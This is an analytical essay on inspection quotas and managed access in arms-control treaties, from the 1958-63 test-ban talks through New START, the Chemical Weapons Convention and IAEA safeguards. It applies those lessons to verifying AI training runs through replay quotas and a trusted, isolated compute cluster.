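The number of visits is given in these games, but governments negotiating a real treaty have to agree on it. Their longest argument about it ran from 1958 to 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. When the talks on inspection failed, the two sides were only four visits a year apart.

### Why a test ban needed a ceiling

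Seismometers record both underground explosions and earthquakes, and in the 1950s seismologists often could not tell them apart. In 1958, scientists from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva and outlined a network of control posts. They expected it to identify at least 90 per cent of disturbances the size of a five-kiloton explosion, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps 100 times a year, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*.

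Data from an American underground test soon upset this estimate. In the spring of 1959 James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, told a meeting with the British that about 1,500 earthquakes a year might need checking. A tester might also be able to muffle an explosion so that it appeared to be a tenth of its real size. At the same meeting, recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan passed on the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's objection that, with some 2,000 earthquakes a year to choose from, the West could find a plausible reason to inspect anywhere it liked. Macmillan had suggested to Khrushchev that limiting the number of inspections would meet this fear.

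The ceiling also offered a way around Moscow's demand for a veto over each inspection. By late April, Soviet negotiators were ready to drop the veto in return for a quota, as Villard reported in *Telegram Supnu 401 From Geneva*. But they opposed tying the quota to the number of unidentified tremors and called its size a political decision. The Americans thought it should be based on the seismology, and the two governments never settled the disagreement.

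For over a year neither side offered a figure, and in 1960 the figures suggested on the Western side ranged from 4 to 75. At a meeting in May, American and British officials planned to open with 20 inspections a year for tremors above magnitude 4.75. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, thought four would do if the Soviet Union accepted nine more seismic stations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. On 26 July the Soviet delegation offered up to three. The American ambassador replied that three was too few for effective deterrence, according to *Memorandum From Farley to Dillon*. In August John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Eisenhower that three was practically the same as none and that Killian considered about 75 the minimum, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*.

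### From twenty to seven

In 1961 the Western governments replaced the single figure with a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists thought there were at most 60 such events a year on their territory, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, in which case the quota would rise by one for every five extra events, up to 20 inspections for 100 events. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, explains the scheme in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Its advantage was that the parties did not have to agree on the seismology first. Whichever scientists were right, an inspector choosing at random would have at least a one in five chance of visiting the site of any given unidentified event, as long as there were no more than 100 a year.

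The American figure then fell as the Vela research programme made earthquakes easier to recognise. In November 1962 Dean mentioned eight to ten inspections. By February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), expected 40 to 50 unidentified events a year, so eight to ten inspections would still cover one in five. Foster believed that intelligence could explain perhaps half of the events, and personally thought six inspections would be acceptable, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Twelve days later Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the number of suspicious events at about 60 and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough to prevent a significant test, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). On 1 April, as ACDA's history of the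 talks recounts, the United States joined Britain in formally proposing seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations.

Each time the United States lowered its proposed quota, the next figure became harder to defend. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet envoy Nikolai Fedorenko argued in January 1963 that the United States had shown its earlier quota to be groundless by cutting it in half. The Americans could have replied that the ratio of inspections to earthquakes had stayed the same while the count of earthquakes fell, but they had abandoned that ratio by the time they lowered the quota to seven.

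### A misunderstanding about three

Moscow withdrew its offer of three inspections in November 1961 and then rejected inspection altogether. On 19 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and again offered two or three, because he believed Dean had said the United States would accept two to four. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten, and that he hoped the Soviet Union would match the American step with one of its own.

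Dean had met the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, twice in New York, without an interpreter. According to Foster's statement in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*, Dean spoke only of "a small number" of inspections on 30 October and gave the figure of eight to ten on 7 November. After the second meeting, a Soviet diplomat checked the figure with Dean's aide and repeated it correctly.

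Zhukov, a Soviet official, told the editor Norman Cousins in Moscow that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had said two or three inspections would be enough. According to Rusk's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, Khrushchev was convinced that three would meet the American requirements, and Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. The surviving notes support Dean, but they are American. Wiesner may well have made an informal remark that Khrushchev took as an offer. Either way, Khrushchev seems to have thought that he had accepted Washington's terms and that Washington had then demanded more.

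Khrushchev had other reasons to stay at three inspections. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, believed that Khrushchev wanted to hide the locations of Soviet missiles and, more importantly, how weak the Soviet Union was. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their talks of July 1962 quotes Thompson's prediction that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections a year at most, and probably none. Khrushchev also held that inspection served no technical purpose and that three was a concession for the sake of agreement, so American seismologists had no argument that could raise the number.

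### What three and seven would have caught

The value of a quota depended on how many earthquakes looked like tests. Suppose that an inspector picks at random among the year's unexplained tremors, of which either one or six are really nuclear tests. (McCone had heard that a new type of bomb would need six or eight tests before it was of even limited use.) These are the chances that the inspector visits the site of at least one test:

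| Unexplained earthquakes a year | One test, 3 visits | One test, 7 visits | Six tests, 3 visits | Six tests, 7 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 14% | 29% | 57% |
| 25 | 12% | 27% | 49% | 82% |

Neither three nor seven inspections offered much protection against a single test. Against a series of tests, seven offered substantially more than three, so the Americans had reason to bargain for the higher number. But halving the number of unexplained earthquakes added almost as much protection as the four extra inspections. If Foster was right about intelligence, Washington could have accepted three inspections and, with the help of intelligence, kept most of the protection it expected from seven inspections alone.

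These figures are rough. Real inspectors would have started with the most suspicious tremors, which raises the chances, but they would also have had to search a large area for a buried explosion, which lowers them. Dean also objected that three inspections would really mean one, because inspectors would never dare to use their last visit, and once they had used one there would be a great debate about using the others.

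### Proposals for bridging the gap

Kennedy and Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev in April 1963 that the difference between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". In their letter, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), they raised an idea from the neutral countries at Geneva that the parties could agree on a quota for several years, with the inspector using more of it in a suspicious year and less in a quiet one. They also described a deadlock over what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number and thought the rest would then be easy, but the Western leaders did not think they could agree on a number until they knew what an inspector would be allowed to do.

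About 38 per cent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35 per cent in Kamchatka, both remote areas in the far east with few military secrets. Wiesner's *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* therefore recommended a five-year quota of 15 inspections for the whole Soviet Union and another ten for the Kuriles alone. Khrushchev could say that he had kept to three a year, while the Americans would have an average of five. The Soviet side had objected that the Americans could use up a multi-year quota in the first year and then break the treaty, so Wiesner proposed allowing no more than four of the 15 and three of the ten in any one year.

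When the American envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow in July, Khrushchev said at once that there would be no inspections, not even the two or three he had offered before. Harriman repeated that the West had no intention of spying. Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The three governments quickly agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban that required no inspections. They signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, and the United States began preparing further underground tests the same month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

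In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a lesson from these talks for limits on AI, arguing that the Soviet figure of three and the American figure of seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. That is true of the final figures, but technical work did narrow the gap. The United States could lower its demand from 20 because seismologists had left fewer earthquakes unexplained. This work didn't change the Soviet figure, which reflected how much foreign access Khrushchev would tolerate.

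### Quotas in later treaties

Later negotiators did agree on numbers, though they counted different things. The treaty texts set these ceilings on routine inspections:

| Agreement | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| IAEA standard agreement (1971) | Days of inspectors' time, according to the type and size of plant |
| INF Treaty (1987) | 20 inspections a year for three years, then 15 for five years, then 10 for five years |
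| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE, 1990) | A percentage of the military units and depots that each state declares |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Two a year at any one plant; for most types of plant, also a yearly limit for each state |
| New START (2010) | 18 a year, 10 at bases with deployed weapons and 8 elsewhere |

The INF Treaty's annual inspection quotas fell over time because inspectors had less to do. Both sides had to destroy their missiles within three years, and after that inspectors only had to check that none had come back. Each side was allowed 185 inspections over 13 years, not counting visits to confirm the initial lists and watch the destruction. Neither side could use more than half of a year's quota in any one allied country that had hosted the missiles.

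New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, down from 28 under START I, which both militaries had found expensive and disruptive. The negotiators combined two kinds of START I inspection, so that a team at a missile base could check the site's data and count a missile's warheads in one visit. Ten such visits did the work of about 20. The treaty reserved the other eight inspections for places such as storage depots and repair plants, which kept those sites from becoming safe places to cheat. The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic, four more than nine full years of both quotas, so they evidently used nearly every visit they had.

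The CFE Treaty limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy equipment in Europe. The number of inspections a country had to accept depended on how many "objects of verification" it declared, which were roughly the regiments, brigades and depots that held such equipment. The annual quota was 10 per cent of that number while countries destroyed their surplus, and 15 per cent later. This spread the burden fairly between large and small armies, but a country could reduce its inspections by declaring fewer units. Allies could also use up a country's quota with friendly inspections, so the treaty allowed a country at most five inspections a year of any one member of its own alliance.

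Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state with N declared plants of the less sensitive types receives at most

3 + 0.05 × N inspections a year, or 20 if that is lower.

A state with 40 such plants can receive up to five inspections, or one for every eight plants. The limit of 20 inspections applies to states with 340 or more plants, so a state with 1,000 receives at most one for every 50. The countries with the largest chemical industries therefore have the lowest rate of inspection.

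In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strictness of their verification. START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54) scored highest. They attribute this more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons, since Washington and Moscow were equally able to demand strict checks of each other. The scores depend on weights that the team chose, but the quotas fit this explanation, because each superpower knew that for every extra visit it asked for, it would have to accept one in return.

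### Inspection effort measured in days

Only states without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA safeguards. West Germany and Japan, which had large nuclear industries, feared that inspectors would disrupt production and carry away trade secrets, benefiting competitors who faced no inspections. President Johnson tried to ease this complaint in 1967 by offering to put American civilian plants under safeguards too. The industrial states also secured the IAEA's ceiling on how much time inspectors could spend in their plants.

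Paragraph 80 of the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets this limit for plants that hold or process more than a small amount of material. A person-day is one inspector with access for up to eight hours. Each reactor or sealed store adds 50 person-days a year to the state's total allowance. A plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, has a maximum of

30 × √E person-days a year, but never less than 450.

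Other plants have a maximum of 100 + 0.4 × E, where E is the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms". Plutonium is counted in ordinary kilograms, while the weight of enriched uranium is multiplied by the square of its enrichment.

A reprocessing plant with a throughput of 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would have a ceiling of 30 × √8,000, or about 2,680 person-days, enough for about nine inspectors working 300 days a year. A plant that handled only 80 kg would have the minimum ceiling of 450 person-days. The large plant processes 100 times as much plutonium, but its ceiling is only six times as high. For each significant quantity processed, the ceiling is 45 person-days at the small plant and 2.7 at the large one.

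The square-root formula suits the operator, and some inspection work, such as reading the accounts, grows little with the size of the plant. But if the goal is always to detect the loss of one bomb's worth of material, the number of containers inspectors must check grows in proportion to the number in the plant. The formula therefore allows the least time, relative to the work required, at the largest plants.

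Chemical companies were more directly involved in setting their limits. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva during the 1980s, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. They supported the ban, partly to separate their business from poison gas, but wanted inspections to be predictable and short. The convention limits routine inspections to 96 hours at plants that handle the more dangerous industrial chemicals on its lists, and 24 hours at most others.

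### One bad site among 35

Russia had about 35 sites open to inspection when New START began. If one of 35 sites held a violation and inspectors visited a new random sample of ten sites each year, their chance of visiting that site in any one year would be 10/35, or 29 per cent. Their chance of missing it three years in a row would be (25/35)³, or 36 per cent, so their chance of visiting it at least once in three years would be 64 per cent.

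Inspectors could raise the chance of visiting any given site by never returning to one until they had seen all the others. After three years they would have visited 30 of the 35 sites, and the chance would be 86 per cent. But no visited site would be inspected again for the rest of the cycle, so a party that could move its violation would move it to one of them. A random draw avoids this problem because any site can be inspected again.

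Equal quotas can give unequal coverage. The United States had declared about half as many sites as Russia, so the same quota of 18 inspections covered American sites about twice as densely as Russian ones. Both governments accepted this, perhaps because an equal number is easy to defend at home.

### What an AI agreement would count

An agreement on training runs could limit the number of replayed segments, inspected chips or visits to data centres. Each would need its own quota, because the three kinds of check impose different burdens and catch different violations.

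A quota on replays could be much higher than seven a year, because a replay is less intrusive than a test-ban inspection. Each test-ban inspection would have put a foreign team on Soviet soil, at a place the other side had chosen. For a replay, the developer only sends files to the trusted cluster, and nobody has to close a building or cover a missile. Developers would still want some limit, because each replay carries some risk to their secrets.

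The ceiling on replays should rise in proportion to the declared computation. Suppose every segment contains 10^22 operations and the inspector wants a 95 per cent probability of detecting 10^25 falsified operations, or 1,000 segments. A run of 10^26 operations has 10,000 segments and needs 30 replays. A run ten times as large has 100,000 segments and needs about 300. In both cases the replays take 0.3 per cent of the run's computation. If the ceiling instead rose with the square root of the run's size, as in the IAEA's formula, the larger run would receive 95 replays and the probability of detection would fall to about 62 per cent. With a flat limit of 30, like the one that favours the largest chemical industries, the probability would be 26 per cent.

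The number of chips in the ownership register would be a better basis for chip-check quotas than declared computation, because sales records can partly confirm it. If quotas depended on declared computation, a developer that left out a large run would face fewer checks, as a country could under the CFE Treaty by declaring fewer regiments. A minimum like the IAEA's 450 person-days would also help, because it would not shrink if a party left items off its declaration.

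Visits to data centres would bring back most of the difficulties of the 1963 negotiations. Daley expects better AI analysis to let inspectors infer more from what they see, including things the agreement does not cover. If so, hosts will have more to lose from each visit, and governments will want fewer visits. Wan and colleagues think that AI agreements are more likely to rely on reporting and agreed triggers than on deep access. Replays cannot replace these visits because they test only declared runs.

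A visit to a data centre may also reveal less than a visit to a missile base. If inspectors visit ten of 35 data centres a year, at random times, and can see only what the chips are doing that day, they have a 7 per cent chance of being present during a secret 90-day run at one of the 35. Logs that the owner cannot alter, such as the chip snapshots in Shavit's design, would raise this towards 29 per cent, the chance that inspectors visit that data centre at all during the year.

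Some visits would follow up unexplained readings from power meters or other sensors, and the same arithmetic applies to these as to unexplained earthquakes. With 50 unexplained readings a year and seven visits, a single secret run would have about a 14 per cent chance of attracting a visit. Better sensors, or a procedure that lets the owner explain a reading by supplying records, would help the inspector more than a few extra visits. They would also be easier to negotiate, unless the sensors themselves required more access. In an earlier memorandum to Kennedy, in 1962, Wiesner warned that a well-designed network of unmanned seismic stations would reduce the need for inspections but might require more access to the Soviet Union overall.

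### Who pays

International inspectorates divide inspection costs in different ways. IAEA members pay for safeguards through the agency's budget. Operators pay their own ordinary expenses, but the agency reimburses extraordinary costs it caused and agreed to in advance. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that owns chemical weapons normally pays for the inspectors who monitor their storage and destruction, while the OPCW's common budget covers routine industry inspections.

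Replays are cheap enough for either side to pay for them. The example run of 50,000 chips for 90 days takes 108 million chip-hours, and replaying 295 of its 10,000 segments takes about 3.2 million. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the replays would add about $6 million to the run's $216 million cost. A developer that had to pay for every replay would want a low ceiling on the number of replays, while an inspectorate that had to pay might be unable to afford its full quota. Requiring the developer to pay for replays up to the ceiling, as a condition of training large models, would at least ensure that the inspector could use the whole quota.

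The size of the trusted cluster would also limit the number of replays. A cluster of 500 chips could supply about 4.4 million chip-hours a year, enough to replay 4 per cent of one such run, whatever quota the agreement set. A party that wanted fewer replays could agree to a high quota and then resist buying more chips. Negotiators would have to fix the cluster's capacity together with the quota, and revise both as training runs grow. Villard's delegation suggested such a review in 1959, for a quota that nobody ever used. The parties would have reset the quota at regular intervals, and either could have left the treaty if they failed to agree.

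## Managed access: letting inspectors in while keeping secrets

Soviet leaders resisted test-ban inspections partly because an inspector looking for a buried explosion might also see missile sites and signs of weakness. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem has prevented many agreements that would have left both sides better off. Negotiators have mainly responded with managed access, a set of agreed ways for inspectors to answer their question while the host keeps its other secrets.

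### Proof that also exposes weakness

Coe and Vaynman model two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to monitor it. The more access the monitor has, the higher the probability τ that it notices secret arming. That probability must reach some minimum, τ_min, or the host will do better by cheating. But access also shows the monitor things that would help it in a war or an arms race, such as gaps in the host's defences. Above some maximum, τ_max, the monitor would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The host can foresee this and will refuse. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if

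τ_min ≤ τ_max

If the monitor needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and the host can safely allow enough access for an 80 per cent chance, they can agree on anything in between. But if the same inspections would take the monitor through a base full of other weapons, the host's limit might fall to 40 per cent, and no level of access would suit both. The monitor's minimum rises when the host could arm quickly or when the weapon would greatly change the balance of power. The host's maximum falls when the host keeps other secrets in the same place as the weapon.

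In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the host could give inspectors more access until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This assumes that enough access can reveal any violation, which is more plausible for a missile factory than for an AI model that fits on a few disks.

In the 1990s, the security office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff about weapons could also learn how to overthrow him. The United States was trying to do that, and the CIA reportedly had people in the inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections of the office and the presidential palaces, and the United States took this as evidence that Iraq still had weapons, which it no longer did. In the 1930s, Britain similarly opposed inspections of land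 and air forces because they would reveal its military weakness, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain and other governments did agree to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards without inspections.

The INF Treaty talks show how changing the inspection method can make inspections acceptable to both sides. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American stealth and radar work. In the second round, it proposed close monitoring of a single Soviet missile factory. A sensor at the exit would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of the permitted missiles made there. Both sides accepted this, although the Soviet Union could still have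 hidden some violations.

The sensor was only one reason for the agreement. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were using secrecy more to cover up waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, argues that enforcement matters only once rivals are open to a deal in principle, and Panda and McKeon likewise put politics first. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult because the trade-off is severe, since inspections mild enough for the host to accept will not satisfy the other side's hawks. The INF talks fit either account, but the sensor at least made possible an agreement that willing leaders could sign.

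### Britain practises on itself

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention needed a method that would work at any site, including secret military ones. Between about 1988 and 1990, Britain carried out six practice challenge inspections at its own government facilities. A defence minister told Parliament that the aim was to see whether the country could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). Britain was the first country to do this kind of practical work, and it gave the negotiators in Geneva an analysis, *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (UK government, 1990). Reports followed in 1991 on two joint exercises with Germany and on practice inspections at civil chemical plants, according to the list of documents in CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*.

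*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker 2002) records the lessons that John Walker of the British Foreign Office drew from the trials at government sites. The most important was that a host can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if it prepares the site carefully. Hosts should be completely open where they have nothing to protect, because inspectors will then trust them more where they do. They should not guess at answers. Paperwork that domestic law already requires, such as safety records, can partly substitute for inspection. But hosts can also be too helpful, and in some trials the inspectors began to suspect that their guides were leading them away from something.

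These exercises are better evidence about protecting secrets than about catching violators, since protection was one of their main purposes. The teams were also small, with around ten people, while a large chemical complex might need 30 inspectors. Britain thought the exercises worth continuing and held another in June 1999, two years after the convention took effect (Hansard, 1999).

The convention includes both aims that Britain had tested. An inspected state has the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance. It also has the right to protect sensitive installations and any confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons (Gade 2013, *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*).

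### What a host may cover, and what it owes in return

The convention's rules for these inspections, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, allow the host to:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- put shrouds over displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether chemicals on the treaty's lists, or their breakdown products, are present;
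- let inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings or rooms to enter, which the convention calls random selective access;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

The host must still allow as much access as it can, subject to any constitutional rules on property and searches, and may not use these measures to conceal a violation. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, it might lift part of a shroud or let them look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors, in turn, must start with the least intrusive method they consider acceptable and may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

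A host that shrouds an item must try to offer other proof of compliance, because otherwise it could easily hide a violation under the shroud. But the host is only required to try, and inspectors may leave unconvinced. The experts at Tucker's workshop expected that a violator would keep inspectors out of the incriminating building, because refusing access would do it less political damage than being caught. They also thought managed access did little for inspectors, who tend to grow suspicious when a host asks for a lot of it.

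Their fictional exercise showed how a host can misuse random selection. The host let the inspectors enter five randomly chosen rooms out of the 15 in a secret laboratory, as evidence that none of the 15 contained anything illegal. If one room did, the inspectors had a one in three chance of entering it. If three rooms did, the chance of entering at least one of them was 74 per cent. Some participants thought the inspectors should have refused these terms, because random selection works best on a row of similar bunkers, where a violation would probably occupy several of them. These participants would have asked to walk past all 15 rooms with the doors open before choosing five.

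Limits on sample analysis also weaken inspections. The OPCW's instruments use "blinding" software with five settings, each hiding more of the result than the last. At the strictest setting, the screen shows only whether one of the most dangerous listed chemicals is present. The chemist cannot tell whether the match was exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working. A new poison that is not on the lists produces no result. The experts preferred to run the full analysis with the host's staff watching.

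### Panels around the centrifuges at Resende

The managed-access rule for nuclear inspections is in Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that extends the IAEA's rights beyond the material a state has declared. A state may ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that could help others build a bomb. But the arrangements may not prevent the agency from doing what it needs to do to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. This is firmer than the chemical rule, which only requires the host to try, because it protects the inspectors' ability to reach a conclusion.

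Other articles allow alternatives to access at many places outside nuclear sites. A state that cannot provide access there must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency "without delay, through other means", in the text reprinted by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). For example, if the agency wants to take environmental samples at a location it has chosen, the state can offer a neighbouring one instead. The protocol does not provide this alternative on a declared nuclear site.

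In 2004, Brazil, which had not signed an Additional Protocol, and the IAEA disagreed over access to a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005), Brazil said its centrifuges contained new technology that it had to protect from competitors, while the agency wanted to see more of them to make sure no material was going to a weapons programme. The association reported at the time that in April Brazil hid many of the centrifuge parts from inspectors and let them watch only the uranium entering and leaving. In October, Brazil showed them the pipes and valves but kept the rest behind panels.

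Brazil wanted to hide the bearings in its centrifuges from inspectors. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* explains that the centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and that Brazil reportedly doubted it could cover them in the two hours between an inspector's request and entry. Under the apparent compromise, Brazil could keep covers over the bearings in the first part of the plant but had to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA also planned extra seals and cameras where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

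That was a sensible division, since an inspector can check for rearranged pipes, or for uranium fed through a second time, without seeing a bearing. But the Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argues that Brazil was more likely using the panels to hide where the design came from, since a German centrifuge expert whom Brazil had arrested in 1996 may have helped its programme. The agreement could not settle this, because the panels might have been concealing the design's origin. Managed access can protect a secret only if the parties first agree which questions inspectors are entitled to have answered.

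### Covers over warheads, and machines that answer yes or no

The covers over New START warheads hid their shape but let inspectors count them, which was all the inspectors needed to do. Inspectors used the neutron detector only on objects that the host said were not nuclear. A reading close to the natural background confirmed this without revealing anything about a real warhead. Under the earlier START I treaty, the United States complained that Russian covers were sometimes so large that its inspectors could not confirm the number of warheads underneath.

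To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, or plutonium from one, an inspector has to measure its radiation, which also carries information about the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. They developed an information barrier, a device that takes the full measurement internally and shows only whether the object meets agreed criteria. The container had to hold plutonium, the plutonium had to be weapons-grade, and there had to be more than a set amount of it. A light for each criterion showed the inspector whether the container had passed, without revealing the plutonium's exact mass or composition. The three parties built prototypes but never brought an inspection agreement into force.

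Britain and Norway began developing a simpler and cheaper barrier in 2007. The UK government (2010) says a barrier is needed because a close look at a warhead would reveal national secrets and break the Non-Proliferation Treaty's rules against helping other states obtain nuclear weapons. The partners tested their methods in exercises where Norway played the country with nuclear weapons and Britain the country without. They used a harmless radioactive source in place of plutonium.

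Nobody has fully solved the problem of who should build the device. If the inspector supplies it, the host will worry that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement. If the host supplies it, the inspector will worry that the light turns green whatever is in the container. Taking the device apart afterwards would settle the inspector's doubts, but the host cannot allow that because the device may still hold data from a real warhead.

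One approach is to build ten identical devices, choose one at random for the measurement, and let the inspector dismantle the other nine. If the host has rigged one of the ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that the inspector will dismantle it. However, if the host has rigged all ten in a way the inspector cannot recognise, choosing at random does not help. Designers therefore keep the electronics as simple as they can. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype built around a 1970s processor with a few thousand transistors. They reasoned that nobody would have sabotaged the processor decades before anyone thought of using it this way.

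### Replay behind a barrier

The trusted cluster in the AI proposals is an information barrier for training runs, because the inspector sees only its verdict. Most of the older techniques have a counterpart:

| At a weapons base or chemical plant | In a check of a training run |
|---|---|
| Remove papers and log off computers | Give the inspector hashes instead of the transcript |
| Cover equipment and warheads | Replay segments on an isolated cluster |
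| Open a random choice of buildings | Replay a random choice of segments |
| Report only whether a listed chemical is present | Report only pass or fail |
| Lift part of a shroud, or offer other proof | Repeat a failed replay with both sides present, or release more detail |

An inspector could recover a short list of settings from its hash by hashing every plausible version until one matched. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random number to each file before hashing it, and giving that number only to the cluster. The size of a checkpoint also reveals roughly how many weights the model has, so the developer would have to pad its files to a standard length to keep that secret.

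Random selection protects an AI developer's secrets much less than it protects a chemical plant's. An inspector who enters five of a plant's 15 rooms learns nothing about the other ten. But replaying even one segment of a training run requires a full checkpoint, which contains every weight in the model, and a checkpoint from the last days of training is a nearly finished model. Replaying 30 segments instead of 300 saves work and gives a thief fewer opportunities, but any one of them could be enough to steal the model. Protecting the developer's secrets therefore depends almost entirely on the security of the cluster where the segments are replayed.

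If only the verdict leaves the cluster, the developer reveals very little. A pass or fail is one bit, so 295 replays reveal at most 295 bits, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 trillion bits. But a few bits can matter if the inspector chooses the questions freely. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one item from a million, such as a particular source of training data. An agreement would therefore have to limit what inspectors may test as well as how many tests they may run.

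Shavit's idea that inspectors should keep a stock of secret tests conflicts with the developer's wish to read any program before it runs on the model's weights, in case it is written to leak them. The inspector could hand over a test after the developer has committed to its training transcript but before the cluster runs the test. Each test would then surprise the developer only once, so the inspector would need a steady supply of new ones. If the two sides instead agree on a fixed list of tests, those tests will miss new kinds of violation, which is the difficulty the OPCW has with unlisted poisons.

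If the cluster reports only "fail", the inspector cannot tell a forged segment from a faulty chip or an unlucky rounding error. The strictest blinding software has the same weakness. The parties could agree in advance that, after a failure, the cluster will repeat the replay, then report how far apart the two sets of weights were, and only then let a few named people examine the segment in the developer's presence. The inspector could also submit segments from its own model, some of them deliberately falsified, to check that the cluster still fails the false ones.

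### Who can trust the cluster

A trusted cluster needs the same kind of chip that the developer used to reproduce the developer's rounding errors closely, so it cannot use a processor from the 1970s. An NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors, too many for any inspector to check for a hidden function. The supplier is also likely to come from one of the two rival countries. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold to Chinese customers, and the company denied that its chips had any back doors. American inspectors would be just as wary of a cluster built from Chinese processors.

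Firmware is also hard to verify. An inspector can compare the hash of a chip's firmware with that of the approved version, but the chip itself reports the hash, and a chip with altered hardware could report the approved hash while running something else. The manufacturer can usually install new firmware too, so a chip that reported accurately when inspectors tested it may not do so later. With Shavit's snapshots, this weakness affects every chip in the data centre, while a trusted cluster limits it to a few hundred chips that both sides can guard.

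Isolating the cluster addresses much of the developer's fear of theft. Even a sabotaged chip cannot send the weights anywhere if the cluster is in a shielded room whose only outgoing connection is a single light, and if both sides watch the destruction of the cluster's storage afterwards. The obvious place for such a room is the developer's own site, where the weights already are.

Isolation does not protect the inspector against a false pass. To reduce that risk, the two sides could buy more chips than they need on the open market and draw lots for which ones to install, as with the ten radiation detectors. Test segments with known errors would expose a cluster that passes everything, but not one that works correctly until it receives a secret signal, which the developer could hide in its own training data. As with the detectors, the inspector could not take a chip away for examination once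 the chip had held the developer's weights.

The parties might hand the cluster to a neutral country or an international agency. Coe and Vaynman note that in principle a third party removes the trade-off, because it can see everything and report only whether the host has complied. In practice, both sides must believe that the third party will report what it finds and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it, and Iraq had good reason to doubt that its inspectors were free of spies.

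### Whether better analysis will make this easier

Baker expects that preparation could reduce developers' worries about secrecy to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. He means that states adopted at least one nuclear verification system despite a similar or greater difficulty, and that it succeeded. The main preparation would be developing secure ways to inspect AI chips without revealing anything about the work done on them. Developers might still dislike having inspectors and their equipment close to sensitive material, but states accepted this at nuclear sites.

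Daley is less hopeful, because the AI analysis that helps an inspector detect violations also exposes more of the host's other secrets. If the host restricts the data to protect those secrets, its compliance is less certain, and domestic opponents of the agreement will use that uncertainty to demand more access. Daley therefore thinks that progress on one of the familiar problems of verification can make another worse.

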